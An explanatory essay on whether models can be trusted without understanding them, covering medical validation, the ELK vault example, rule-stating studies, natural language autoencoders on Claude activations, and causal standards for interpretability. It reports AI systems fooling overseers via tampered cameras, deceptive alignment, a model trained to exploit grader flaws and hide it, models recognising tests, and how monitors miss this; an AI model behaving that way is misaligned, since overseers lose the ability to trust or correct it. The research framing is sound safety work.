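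These cases show that people should retest a model in each new setting, but not that they have to understand its concepts. Staff in Thailand could discover the lighting problem just by using the system. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. But retesting takes time, and the results may no longer apply if a hospital buys a new scanner a month later.

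A good average result can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 10,000 pneumonia patients include 300 with asthma, and a hospital starts using a model that has learned the asthma rule:

| Patients | Deaths without the model | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,700 without asthma | 970 (10%) | 873 (9%) |
| 300 with asthma | 15 (5%) | 45 (15%) |
| All 10,000 | 985 | 918 |

The model prevents 67 deaths overall but triples deaths among asthmatics. A trial that reports only total deaths would favour it. Researchers could compare deaths among asthmatics separately, but they would have to think of doing so. A doctor reading a GA2M can notice the asthma term without looking for it, and correct it.

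Doctors also have to decide when to overrule a model. If a model disagrees with a radiologist about an X-ray, it may have found a sign of disease that she missed, or it may be relying on something irrelevant, such as the patient's shoulders. A trial can show how often the model is right, but not which of these has happened. Grote worries that London's approach would leave doctors with little to do except defer to the model.

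Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma take a position between London's and Grote's. They would judge a model by validation, robustness checks, its record in use and expert knowledge, with transparency as a further safeguard. Grote finds these conditions too vague to apply as they stand. He prefers networks with some readable parts, such as one that examines mammograms by comparing them with earlier cases, as radiologists do.

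### When people can't check the outcome

A trial needs an outcome that people can measure, such as whether the patient died. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system whose results can look good to people without being good.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that controls the security equipment of a vault with a diamond inside. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system took a given series of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to videos people would rate highly. Many of these series of actions are too complicated for people to follow. Actions that lead to a highly rated video might protect the diamond, but they might instead swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera.

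To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's representation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they know the answer, including some obvious tampering. They hope the reporter will then give true answers in cases they can't judge.

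Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

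| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tapes a photograph over the camera | Obviously a photograph | No | No |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake video | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only cases like the first three, so both reporters get the same loss. One new sum was enough to rule out the wrong readings of the digit sums, but people can't correctly label the vault example that would distinguish the two reporters.

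Human mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases, a perfect human simulator will match the wrong labels and a perfect direct translator won't, so training will favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways to fool them.

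The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's representation. This might help because a simulator needs only the video and the planned actions. But the simulator could use the representation as a source of random numbers. If a person would see a 10% chance of tampering, the reporter could say "tampering" in 10% of such cases, chosen by some irrelevant detail of the representation. Its answers would then be sensitive to the representation without depending on whether tampering had occurred.

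How hard it is to get a direct translator depends partly on whether the predictor has human concepts. If it already represents something close to "the diamond is on the pedestal", the translation is short. If its concepts are very different, imitating a person's beliefs may be simpler and faster than translating, so training may favor imitation. Christiano and colleagues call this part of the problem *ontology identification* and consider it crucial. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, most real cases should be easier than the worst case.

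### Right predictions and wrong rules

*Beyond Prediction*, an October 2026 study, tested whether language models could state rules that would account for their own predictions. The researchers put 100 or 200 labelled examples in a prompt, each with seven or eight attributes that were low, medium or high. The labels followed a hidden rule about at most four of the attributes, such as "the first is high and the third is low or medium". The researchers checked that the examples ruled out every other rule of the permitted kind.

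They then asked four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, to label new cases, and separately asked them to state the rule. The models labeled 67–83% of cases correctly, but the rules they stated gave the correct label in only 50–63%, where guessing would score 50%. When a model labeled a case correctly, its stated rule gave the wrong label 32–39% of the time. The models were much more accurate when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so the gap isn't just due to trouble applying rules.

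The stated rules usually included too many attributes, averaging 6.6 to 7.5, and none listed exactly the ones that mattered. A few unnecessary conditions can make a rule much less accurate, even if it also contains all the right ones. Suppose a model finds the right conditions but adds four irrelevant ones, each of which two-thirds of cases meet by chance. Only (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, of the true positives will satisfy all four. If half of the test cases are positive, the rule's accuracy will be about 60%.

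This gap may mean that the models represented the rule but failed to put it into words, or that they never had it. The second explanation fits their 67–83% accuracy fairly well, since a model could reach that level by comparing new cases with similar examples. The study didn't look inside the models, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also tested models that are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

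Training can close the gap. Before training, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64% of cases correctly and never recovered the full rule. After the researchers trained it both to predict cases and to state rules of the form "at least m of these conditions hold", it predicted 98% of new cases correctly and recovered 97% of the rules. It did about as well on two other kinds of rule. Training it only to state rules taught it to state them but reduced its prediction accuracy to chance.

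This agrees with the earlier evidence that labelled examples work when people know which concept they want. But the researchers had written the rules themselves, so they had the correct answers to train on. People questioning the vault's predictor wouldn't have correct answers for the cases that worry them most.

### Translating activations into text

One way round the shortage of correct answers is to train a translator without asking it any questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this for Anthropic's Claude models. They work with activations, the numbers that make up a model's representation at one layer:

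1. They record the activations h for one token as the model reads a text.
2. A *verbaliser*, which starts as a copy of the model, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to a few hundred words.
3. A *reconstructor*, another copy with its later layers removed, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activations, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

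This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text up to that token. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. As with ordinary prediction, a good score didn't ensure that people could understand the intermediate steps.

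After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Full training raised this to 60–80%. The remaining variation may include noise, but it may also include distinctions that are hard to put into words.

The researchers checked the descriptions in several ways:

- **Private codes.** The two copies might have learned to pass information through odd word choices. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.
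- **Interventions.** Claude was writing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse ones, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. Strong enough changes shifted the rhyme towards "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time.
- **Other evidence.** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested a fault in the training data. The researchers then found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

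The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes are more often true than those about specific details, and so are statements that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. But these tests cover only statements about the text, which people can check by reading it. The same patterns may not hold for statements about the model's reasoning. Trusting those because the easily checked ones were right would carry the same risk as trusting the vault's reporter.

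Even imperfect descriptions may reveal something that tests of behaviour miss. Barez and colleagues warn that such tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. The descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, while a drug works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. This weakens London's comparison with drugs, at least for such models.

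The method can also miss things. In one evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. In another experiment, researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to hide this. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour without searching the training data, which agents using sparse autoencoders didn't do reliably. But descriptions from a later layer didn't mention the cause.

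In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools of this kind were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The false statements and missed suspicions support that caution. According to the update, the team still considers the work urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, people will learn less about how models reach their answers by reading what they write.

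### Which findings hold in new settings

Explanations of a model can fail to transfer, just as its performance can. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

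*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds a standard for which claims an explanation may include. It sorts evidence into three levels and illustrates them with a language model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these refusals.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
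| **Association:** a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse | Information about refusal is present in that layer | The model uses that information to refuse |
| **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| **Counterfactual:** on one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

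Suppose an early layer detects that a prompt mentions weapons. This affects both the activations a researcher is studying and, by a separate route, whether the model refuses. A probe on those activations might predict refusals with 95% accuracy, even though changing the activations would have no effect on refusals. The researcher could discover that the activations don't cause refusals by changing them, but not by collecting more data for the probe.

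Several explanations can still fit the result of an intervention. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if every pair of texts a researcher compares differs in both sentiment and topic, the researcher may call the result "sentiment" but has no reason to expect it to track sentiment when the topic stays the same.

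Researchers can therefore expect a claim about a model's concepts to hold in a new setting if they have intervened on the concept and varied it separately from the alternatives, and if they have reason to think that the relevant part of the network works the same way there. If they showed in this way that a COVID-19 network relies on text printed on the X-rays, a hospital that prints different text could expect the network to perform worse there without first testing it on patients. If researchers know only that a change to a model increases refusals on a fixed set of prompts, they have much less reason to expect it to work against a new jailbreak. Like the model's test score, that result may not carry over to new cases, so they would have to test the change on the jailbreak itself.
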